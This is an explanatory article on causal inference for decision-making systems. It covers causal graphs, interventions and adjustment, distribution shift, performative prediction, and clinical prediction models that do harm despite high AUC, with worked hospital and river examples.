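# Learning cause and effect from observational data for systems that make decisions

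## Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

Causal inference is the study of how a change in one thing affects another. It developed in several fields, including genetics, economics, epidemiology and computer science. Much of it uses observational data, which are records of a system that the person collecting them did not manipulate, such as hospital files and sales logs. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions that a study of associations does not.

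A machine-learning model trained on observational data learns correlations between variables, and these are enough for many purposes. The problem is harder for a system that makes decisions, because its choices change the process that produced the data, and the correlations may no longer hold.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Take an invented hospital with 2,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 40% survive without treatment and 60% with it. Among mild cases the figures are 90% and 95%. Treatment therefore raises survival in both groups. The records come out like this:

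| | Treated | Survivors | Untreated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will conclude that treatment costs 21.5 percentage points of survival. The arithmetic is fine. Treated patients really do die more often, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. (Statisticians call a reversal of this kind, between the groups and the total, Simpson's paradox.)

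The bottom row is correct as a forecast. If the doctors carry on as before, and we know only that they treated a new patient, then 63.5% is the right estimate of her chances. The row misleads only as advice about whether to treat, and there is no way in ordinary statistical notation to distinguish the two uses.

### Graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. The hospital's graph has an arrow from severity to treatment, because doctors look at how ill the patient is, and arrows from both severity and treatment to survival. Severity is a confounder, which is a common cause that makes two variables associated even if neither affects the other. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and all the variables that can be reached by following arrows from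 it are its descendants.

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of this sort in the 1920s. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. An arrow from treatment to survival allows for an effect, which may turn out to be zero, while leaving the arrow out assumes there is no effect.

Mechanisms specify the size and form of an effect, which a causal graph alone does not. A mechanism is the rule that produces a variable's value from its direct causes and noise, and a structural causal model is a causal graph together with all its mechanisms and noise distributions. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) writes a mechanism as X := f(parents of X, U), where U is the noise, meaning whatever outside the model also affects X. The colon marks an assignment, so the formula gives the direction of causation.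 If a disease produces a symptom, one can solve the equation for the disease, but that does not mean the symptom causes the disease.

For the hospital, let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be three unrelated random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The whole model is then:

- Severity: the case is severe if U₁ is below 0.5.
- Treatment: the doctor treats a severe case if U₂ is below 0.9, and a mild one if U₂ is below 0.1.
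- Survival: the patient survives if U₃ is below the survival rate for that combination of severity and treatment (below 0.6 for a severe case with treatment, below 0.4 for a severe case without, and so on).

Running these rules for 2,000 patients produces the table above, apart from chance variation. The rules assume that the U terms are unrelated. If frailty affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances, and nobody recorded it, U₂ and U₃ would be linked. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the data include every common cause of the variables in them, which rules out such a link.

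### What conditioning does

The expression P(y | t) means the probability of y among cases where t holds, so P(survival | treated) is 63.5%. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share a value of that variable. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds within every group of cases that share a value of the third.

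The graph determines where to expect independence, based on how arrows meet at a middle variable. In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are normally dependent. Suppose a drug's dose affects survival only through its level in the blood. Dose and survival will be related, but among patients with the same blood level, knowing the dose doesn't help predict survival.

A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way, but because B causes both A and C. If the hospital's treatment did nothing, treated and untreated patients would still differ in survival across the hospital as a whole, but not within the severe cases or within the mild ones.

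By contrast, the outer variables of a collider, A → B ← C, are independent until we condition on the middle one. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed separately, so neither result carries information about the other. If we keep only the pairs in which at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first coin makes a tail on the second certain, while a tail on the first leaves the second at even odds. Selecting on a common effect creates this dependence, even though neither coin affects the other. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider can also create dependence.

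Longer paths are strings of these patterns. A path may run with or against the arrows, and a set of variables Z blocks it in either of two cases: the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or it has a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, state the theorem that makes the definition worth having. Variables that Z d-separates are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph, and variables that it does not d-separate are dependent in at least one. So one can list the independences a graph implies before seeing any data. (A chain and a fork imply the same one, which already hints at a limit on what data can settle.)

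Under causal sufficiency the graph also splits the joint distribution, the probability of each full combination of values, into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

With s for severity, t for treatment and y for survival, the joint distribution in the hospital example is P(s, t, y) = P(s) P(t | s) P(y | s, t). The probability that a patient has a severe case, is treated and survives is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, which matches the 540 out of 2,000 patients in the table.

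Other splits of the joint distribution are equally valid mathematically, but in the causal split each factor describes a mechanism that can change on its own. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitude, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be about the same in both. If the data are split causally, into altitude and then temperature given altitude, only the first factor changes between the countries, whereas both factors change if the data are split into temperature and then altitude given temperature.

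### Intervening

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which replaces its mechanism and leaves the others as they were. In the hospital, do(treated) means treating everyone, however ill. The doctors' rule P(t | s) drops out of the product, and the arrow from severity to treatment disappears from the graph. What is left is

P(s, y | do(t)) = P(s) P(y | s, t)

This is the truncated factorisation. In general one multiplies the factors of all the variables except those the intervention sets, and puts in the set values wherever they appear as parents. Adding up over the values of severity then gives the adjustment formula:

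P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(s) P(y | s, t)

If the hospital treats everyone, survival is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. If it treats no one, survival is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. Treatment therefore raises survival by 12.5 percentage points, even though the bottom row of the table shows survival 21.5 points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

The raw survival rate among treated patients can be written in the same form, as Σₛ P(s | t) P(y | s, t), or 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%. Both sums use the same survival rates, but the weights in the raw figure are the shares of severe and mild cases among treated patients, while those in the adjusted figure are the shares among all patients.

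The left side of the adjustment formula describes outcomes under a treatment policy that no hospital has used, but every term on the right comes from the records. The effect is therefore identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. A randomised trial gets the same number by replacing the doctors' rule for assigning treatment with a coin toss. Both arms then have about the same share of severe cases, and the simple difference in outcomes between them is roughly 12.5 points.

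Severity was enough in this example because it is the only parent of treatment. For larger graphs, Pearl's back-door criterion determines whether a set of variables Z can replace severity in the formula. Z must contain no descendants of the treatment, and it must block every path from treatment to outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The treatment's parents always meet these conditions if the graph has no hidden common causes. Adjusting for every recorded variable is a mistake, because conditioning on a collider can open a path that was blocked.

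Deciding which variables to adjust for requires a causal graph as well as the data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give two real examples in which a comparison reverses when the data are split into groups, but only one calls for adjustment. In a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, stone size is a confounder, so the analyst must adjust for it. In early 2020, the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group but higher in Italy overall, because the people with confirmed cases in Italy were older. In the causal graph they consider plausible, age lies on a path from country to death. Adjusting for age would therefore remove part of the effect of country, so the overall rates are the right comparison for the total effect, provided there are no hidden confounders.

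The formula also requires patients in every cell of the table. Park and Lee describe a clinic whose physicians give every older patient treatment A and everyone else treatment B. In one setting of their model, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for A and 37.5% for B, so B looks better, but giving each treatment to everybody would produce 40% for A and 30% for B. Recording each patient's age would not correct the error, because no older patient received B and the records therefore contain no data on how older patients respond to it. If the confounder is not recorded, the adjustment cannot be computed even when every cell contains patients.

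Some researchers doubt that any of this needs special notation. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, consider a case where people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so higher doses go with longer headaches even if aspirin does nothing. They reach the right answer with ordinary probability by writing one joint model of two settings (the observed one, and one in which somebody assigns the dose) and stating which parts the two share. They see the do-operator as a convenient shorthand for this. They seem right about the notation, but the problem is no easier their way. They still have to assume that the headache mechanism is the same in both settings, which is a causal assumption, and observations from the first setting cannot show that it holds.

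### Three kinds of question

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease or, in the hospital, what share of treated patients survive (63.5%). Doing covers whether taking aspirin will stop a headache, or what share of patients would survive if the hospital treated everyone (77.5%). Imagining covers whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache, or whether a particular patient who died under treatment would have lived without it.

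Answering that last question, a counterfactual, requires the mechanisms as well as a graph and a set of probabilities. We work out what the patient's outcome implies about the noise, change the treatment, and run the mechanisms again. In the model above, a severe patient who died under treatment must have had U₃ at 0.6 or higher. Without treatment, she would have survived only if U₃ were below 0.4, so she would have died anyway.

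We can change one rule so that untreated severe patients survive when U₃ is 0.6 or higher, which is still 40% of them. The hospital's records and the results of any randomised trial would not change, but every severe patient who died under treatment would now have lived without it. Pearl explains that this is because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

An ordinary decision requires answering an interventional question rather than a counterfactual one, because someone choosing a treatment wants to know about an outcome that has not happened yet. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) makes the same distinction, with interventional questions typically looking forward and counterfactual ones looking back. The interventional question must also take into account what the decision-maker already knows about the case. For a severe patient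 the comparison is 60% against 40%, and for a mild one 95% against 90%. A policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action from the available observations, needs such a comparison for every kind of patient it will be applied to.

Counterfactuals are mostly relevant to disputes over blame and compensation, but there are exceptions. In the systems Park and Lee study, an agent can feed different versions of one input to different mechanisms in the same case, so some counterfactual quantities become options the agent can choose between.

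## How predictors fail when conditions change or when people act on them

In the invented hospital, 63.5% was the right survival forecast for a treated patient as long as the doctors kept to their habits. Every predictive model depends on a condition like this, and if the condition fails, the model can be wrong no matter how many records it was trained on. A model can also be wrong because it had too few records, but that problem is much easier to fix.

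### Errors that more data removes

Empirical risk minimisation is ordinary training, which pools all the data and picks the model with the smallest average error on them. The chosen model usually does a little worse on new cases, because it has fitted some of the accidents of its sample. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a standard bound on the gap for models that sort cases into two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

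error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √( [h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / m )

Here m is the number of training cases, and h, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3, since lines can separate three well-placed points under any labelling, but not any set of four. With h = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.16 for 1,000 cases and 0.02 for 100,000. This term is the estimation error, and collecting more records shrinks it.

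The bound assumes that all the cases, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that without this assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. In their example, a vision system that normally recognises cows may miss one on a beach because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in the training pictures, and adding more pictures of cows in pastures would not help.

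### Covariate, label and concept shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a region or a time period, with its own data distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) classifies shifts by which distribution changes. With features X and target Y, covariate shift is a change in P(X), label shift is a change in P(Y), and concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). One event can change several of these at once, and the causal graph determines which ones change.

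Suppose the features cause the target, X → Y, as age and smoking affect the risk of heart disease. If a clinic starts seeing older patients, P(X) changes, but the mechanism for heart disease does not, so P(Y | X) stays the same. A model that predicts the risk correctly at every age remains correct. But a model will predict poorly for older patients if it was trained on very few of them, or if it fitted a straight line to a relationship that looks straight only among the young. More records from the same clinic help only at the ages the clinic sees. If instead a new drug lowers everyone's risk, the mechanism for Y changes. This is called concept shift, and it makes the model overstate the risk at every age.

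The arrow can also run from target to feature, Y → X, as when a disease produces a symptom. Suppose 10% of people have the disease, and the symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Among people with the symptom, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, are sick. Then an epidemic raises the share of sick people to 50%. This is label shift, and P(X | Y) does not change, because the disease produces the symptom as often as before. Now 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%, of people with the symptom are sick, but a model trained before the epidemic still gives 31%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model with the same arithmetic. The correction fails if the disease mutates and stops producing the symptom, because P(X | Y) also changes.

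| Graph | Mechanism that changes | Shift | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | that of X | covariate | P(Y given X) |
| X → Y | that of Y | concept | P(X) |
| Y → X | that of Y | label, which also changes P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
| Y → X | that of X | concept, through a change in P(X given Y) | P(Y) |

Reddy and colleagues attribute most shifts to an unmeasured variable whose distribution differs between environments. If that variable affects both the features and the target, all of these probabilities can change together.

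### A cause and an effect as predictors

Most real models use causes and effects of the target side by side. Let X₁ be the rainfall upstream of a town, Y the level of the river and X₂ the reading of a poor gauge, in convenient units:

- X₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Y = X₁ + N
- X₂ = Y + M

The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, where X₁ is rainfall, Y is the river level and X₂ is the gauge reading. Rainfall differs from the river level by N and the gauge reading differs from it by M, where N and M are unrelated noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two are equally accurate guesses with unrelated errors, the best prediction is their average, and least squares gives 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂. The error is 0.5 N − 0.5 M, whose mean square is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Predicting from rainfall alone gives a mean squared error of 1, which is twice as large.

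Estimation error matters little here. Fitting the two coefficients to n records adds an average of 1/(n − 3) to the mean squared error, or about 0.01 with 100 records. The table excludes this error and shows the errors after various changes.

| What changes | Rainfall and gauge | Rainfall alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average rainfall rises | 0.5 | 1 |
| The gauge gains a constant c | 0.5 + c²/4 | 1 |
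| The gauge comes loose from the river but keeps its mean and its variance of 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The river gains a constant d, say from a dam | 0.5 + d²/4 | 1 + d² |

More rain is a covariate shift, and it harms neither predictor. If someone remounts the gauge and displaces it by c, the prediction shifts by c/2, and rainfall alone becomes the better predictor once |c| exceeds about 1.41. If the gauge comes loose, the model still gives its reading a weight of 0.5. The error is then 0.5 X₁ + N − 0.5 X₂, with a mean square of 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2, compared with 1 for rainfall alone.

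The dam reverses the ranking of the two models because it changes the river's own mechanism. The model with the gauge captures half of that change, while the rainfall model misses all of it. A causal predictor is therefore safe against changes causally downstream of the target, but not against changes in the target's own mechanism. Which predictor does better in a new place depends on which mechanisms tend to differ there.

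The model's coefficients don't show how to lower the river. Its prediction falls by 0.5 for each unit the gauge reading falls, but pushing the needle down doesn't lower the water. The rain coefficient is also misleading, because it is 0.5 when an extra unit of rain actually raises the river by 1. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the same point with two genes that correlate equally well with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces the trait, but knocking out the one that only shares a common cause with it has no effect. More records of the undisturbed river or genes would only make the estimates of the same coefficients more precise.

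### Models in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both it and its successor on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They measured AUC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier tests at outside hospitals found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.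 *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites one of the poor results, in which the usual alert settings caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of alerts were correct.

Wong and colleagues think one reason may be that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order is like the river gauge, an effect whose link to the target depends on local habits. They also mention the labels used in earlier comparisons. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, a model can look worse at one of them even if their patients don't differ.

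The second version did better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Each site had first tuned the model on its past patients, so these results don't show how well an unchanged model would work at a new site. Even with this tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold.

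*Deep Learning Model for Osteoporosis Screening From Chest Radiographs* shows most clearly that it matters where the extra data come from. Trained on all the available X-rays from one site, Ageo, the model had an AUC of 0.898 there and 0.734 at a second site, Misato. The share of cases it caught dropped from 77% at Ageo to 28% at Misato. Adding 250 X-rays from Misato to the training data raised the AUC at Misato to 0.775, and adding 1,000 raised it to 0.827. Larger additions brought no further gain.

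Losses are not always this large. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* pooled studies of intensive-care models and found that AUC tended to fall at new hospitals, but by less than earlier work had suggested. The review warns that AUC can fail to show how much less useful a model has become. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making none on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

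A model can also get worse while it stays at one site. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four medical systems for 18 to 24 months at one healthcare organisation that left the models and their thresholds unchanged. The AUC of a system that predicts transfers to intensive care fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months of use. Its calibration worsened more, with the calibration slope falling from 1.01 to 0.71. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. The declines were associated much more with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients' demographics. These are associations in four systems, but they suggest that the way the features were recorded had changed more than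 the patients had.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the cases so far, conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but they can also change because people use it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others (Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

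Asthma patients in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. In the causal graph, asthma affects death along two paths, a harmful direct path and a protective path through treatment. The "low risk" prediction was correct under existing practice, but using it to send asthma patients home could have been fatal, because they would have lost the care that kept their risk low. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the low death rate and included very few asthma patients whom doctors had treated lightly.

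The researchers spotted this because they could read the rule. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because nobody could check what similar patterns it had learned.

### Predictions that change their own target

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for cases in which a prediction affects the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment. The performative risk of a model with parameters θ is its average error on D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying it, rather than on the data it was trained on.

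Long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Other economists replied in the 1950s that forecasters can allow for a forecast's influence if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

When drivers react to a traffic forecast, whether retraining makes it accurate can depend on how strongly they react. Suppose the delay would be 60 minutes without a published forecast, and each minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to shorten the actual delay by a minute. A forecast of p then produces a delay of 60 − p. A model trained on traffic without forecasts predicts 60, which reduces the delay to 0. Retrained on that result, it predicts 0, and the delay returns to 60. Retraining will alternate between the two forever,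 although a forecast of 30 would have been correct. If drivers reacted half as strongly, successive forecasts would be 60, 30, 45 and 37.5, and would eventually settle at 40. Better measurement in any one round would only give a more exact figure for a delay that the next forecast will change.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention and models the prediction as a direct cause of the outcome. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, whose predicted house prices affect what buyers pay. Records from a single deployed model may not be enough to measure this effect. Houses with the same features always get the same prediction, so the data contain no direct comparison between a high and a low prediction for such houses.

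In medicine, people often predict an outcome in order to change it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, which keep the blood pressure from dropping. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and it looks less accurate the better the treatment works.

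### Accurate models that do harm

The opposite case is worse, since a model can look accurate because it is doing harm. Suppose the invented hospital trains a model to predict survival from severity alone. The model gives 58% for severe cases and 90.5% for mild ones, which is exactly right under the doctors' existing habits. The hospital then bases treatment on the model in one of two ways, with the following results for 2,000 patients:

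| Who receives treatment | Severe cases surviving | Mild cases surviving | Survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 58% | 90.5% | 1,485 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with predicted survival above 75% | 40% | 95% | 1,350 | 0.81 |
| Only patients with predicted survival below 75% | 60% | 90% | 1,500 | 0.70 |

Treating only the patients with good prospects leads to 135 more deaths but raises the AUC by 0.10, because it widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes. Treating only those with poor prospects saves 15 lives but lowers the AUC slightly. A hospital that used AUC to choose between the two rules would therefore pick the one that leads to more deaths.

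*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of how predictors can cause harm when people act on them. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a shorter life expectancy, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited from it, and the model's AUC stays high despite the harm.

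The theorems cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. A new rule then changes the treatment of only one group, so any change in AUC comes from that group. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects, a rise in AUC means that the patients who lost their treatment are doing worse. If it used to treat no one, the same rise means that the newly treated patients are doing better. A change in AUC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the earlier policy. In simulations, harmful rules could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The work uses no patient data, so it shows that such models are possible but not how common they are. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with poor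 prospects, on the assumption that it would be futile.

Checking calibration is more informative, but a loss of calibration is hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if the new rule changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A model that improves or worsens outcomes must therefore lose its calibration. In the hospital, 40% of severe cases survive under the harmful rule, compared with a forecast of 58%, and that gap should raise an alarm. But Kopanitsa's systems also drifted out of calibration, and their drift was associated with missing and late data. A hospital could not tell from the gap alone whether it was seeing the effect of a harmful rule or a problem with its data.

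Retraining can stop the alarm without correcting the harm. A model fitted to the records from the harmful rule predicts 40% for severe cases and 95% for mild ones. It is perfectly calibrated, but its use leads to the same patients going untreated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently, even when they influence the outcome, but adds that they are not always desirable. The new records also contain no treated severe cases, so they add no evidence that treatment helps these patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical version with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, a rule denies the machine to anyone below 10%, and after retraining the prediction for these patients is 0%.

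Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance. They recommend instead a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups' patients is the effect of using the model, whatever its AUC. As Balcarcel and colleagues point out, such trials are expensive and can take years. By the end, the patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs testing again.

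## Why different causal graphs can fit the same data

The adjustment for severity in the invented hospital relied on knowing the causal graph. In general, a system can't learn that graph from the same records, because different graphs can produce exactly the same data and yet imply different effects for the same action.

### Three models of one correlation

Suppose X and Y are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Let U₁, U₂ and H be normal variables that are independent of one another, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the following models produces these data.

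| Graph | Mechanisms | Mean of Y after do(X = 1) | Mean of X after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X := U₁, Y := 0.6X + 0.8U₂ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y → X | Y := U₂, X := 0.6Y + 0.8U₁ | 0 | 0.6 |
| X ← H → Y, with H hidden | X := √0.6 H + √0.4 U₁, Y := √0.6 H + √0.4 U₂ | 0 | 0 |

Suppose X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. This distribution can arise if X causes Y, if Y causes X, or if a hidden variable causes both. In the first model, Y is 0.6X plus independent noise with variance 0.64, so its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and its covariance with X is 0.6. The second model swaps X and Y. In the third, X and Y are each √0.6 times a hidden variable with variance 1, plus separate independent noise with variance 0.4. Each then has variance 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and their covariance is √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. The means, variances and correlation completely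 determine a joint normal distribution, so any set of records is equally probable under all three models. In each model, Y averages about 0.6 among records with X near 1, but setting X to 1 changes the mean of Y only if X causes Y.

If X affects Y and a hidden variable H affects both, the correlation between X and Y determines neither the size nor the sign of X's effect. For example, let X := H and Y := bX + (0.6 − b)H + 0.8U₂, where b is the effect of X on Y. In the observational data X always equals H, so b cancels and Y = 0.6X + 0.8U₂ whatever b is. After do(X = 1), H still has mean 0, so the mean of Y is b, which could be 3 or −2.

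We can say slightly more if the outcome is yes or no. Suppose nobody at the hospital recorded severity. The hospital treated 1,000 of its 2,000 patients, and 635 of those survived. If it had also treated the other 1,000, anywhere from none to all of them might have survived, so overall survival would have been between 31.75% and 81.75%. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 850 survived, so survival would have been between 42.5% and 92.5% if the hospital had treated no one. The effect of treatment is therefore somewhere between −60.75 and +39.25 percentage points, and data on more patients in the same proportions would not narrow this range.

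Beretta (2026) states in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that, for any joint distribution of two variables X and Y, one can write Y as a function of X and independent noise, or X as a function of Y and independent noise. More data does not help determine which variable is the cause, though restricting the form of the functions can.

People often decide which way causation runs without noticing that they have used outside knowledge. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a person who is sick on half of all days, and who sees a doctor the next day with probability 80% if sick and 20% if not. A model in which doctor's visits cause sickness fits these records perfectly. If somebody pays the person $100 to see a doctor, that model predicts an 80% chance of sickness, while a model in which sickness causes visits leaves it at 50%. We reject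 the first model because we know what doctors do and because the sickness came before the visit.

### Markov equivalence

Some differences between graphs show up in data, because a collider implies a different independence than a chain or a fork does. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and any distribution that factorises along one of them factorises along the others.

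Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a simple test for Markov equivalence in 1990. Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders, which are patterns A → B ← C with no arrow between A and C.

With three variables and no hidden common causes there are 25 possible graphs, which the test sorts into 11 classes:

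| Arrows | Graphs | Classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | the empty graph |
| One | 6 | 3 | for each pair, the two directions |
| Two | 12 | 6 | for each middle variable, the collider alone, and the two chains with the fork |
| Three | 6 | 1 | all six graphs |

The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y form one equivalence class. Bareinboim and colleagues use the two chains to show that equivalent graphs can imply different effects of an intervention. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, Z copies X with a 10% chance of error, and Y copies Z with the same chance of error. Setting X to 1 then makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the copying runs from Y to Z to X instead, the observational data follow the same distribution, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y equals 1 at 50%.

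The hospital's graph joins all three pairs of variables, so it belongs to the class of six. It implies no independences at all, and the original table fits every graph in the class. Applying the truncated factorisation to each one gives three different answers:

| Causal order | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, treatment, survival | 77.5% | 65% | +12.5 |
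| Treatment first (2 graphs) | 63.5% | 85% | −21.5 |
| Survival before treatment (3 graphs) | 74.25% | 74.25% | 0 |

Here the order of events is enough to choose between the graphs, since doctors judge severity before they treat and survival comes last. Many datasets don't record the order of events, such as a survey that asks about income, health and diet on the same day.

The choice of graph within a class doesn't affect forecasts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that any graph in the class can be used to describe the observed distribution. The choice matters once someone deletes arrows to represent an intervention.

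### The size of the search

Finding even the right class is hard, because the number of graphs grows so fast. Robert Robinson published a formula for it in 1973. If a(n) is the number of graphs on n labelled variables, with a(0) = 1, then

a(n) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ C(n, k) 2^(k(n−k)) a(n−k), for k from 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables that have no parents, each of which may or may not send an arrow to each of the other n − k. The alternating signs correct for double counting. For three variables this gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. There are 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer checking a billion graphs a second would need about 132 years for ten variables. Grouping the ten-variable graphs into classes helps little, since about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes remain.

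A clever search need not look at every graph, but finding the best one can still be hard. Many methods score each graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and look for the highest score. David Chickering proved in 1996 that this problem is NP-hard for a standard score, even if no variable may have more than two parents. A method that always solved it quickly could be used to solve every problem in the large class NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method. In 2004 Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed that a version with at most three parents is NP-hard even with unlimited data and a search method that can get an instant, correct answer to any question about independence. These results concern the worst case, and some restricted versions are easier. For example, a program can find the best graph quickly if no variable may have more than one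 parent.

Even with enough computing power to score every possible graph, an algorithm would still be left with a class of Markov equivalent graphs.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their theorem uses the three layers of questions described earlier: observational (layer 1), interventional (layer 2) and counterfactual (layer 3). Write M ∼ᵢ M′ if two structural causal models give the same answer to every question at layer i. Layer j collapses to a lower layer i, relative to the true model M\*, if

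M\* ∼ᵢ M implies M\* ∼ⱼ M, for every model M of the same measured variables

A higher layer collapses to a lower one when any model that matches the truth at the lower layer also matches it at the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, any model that fit the observational data would give the correct effect of every intervention. By the theorem, the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. So for almost all models, the lower-layer data cannot answer some higher-layer question.

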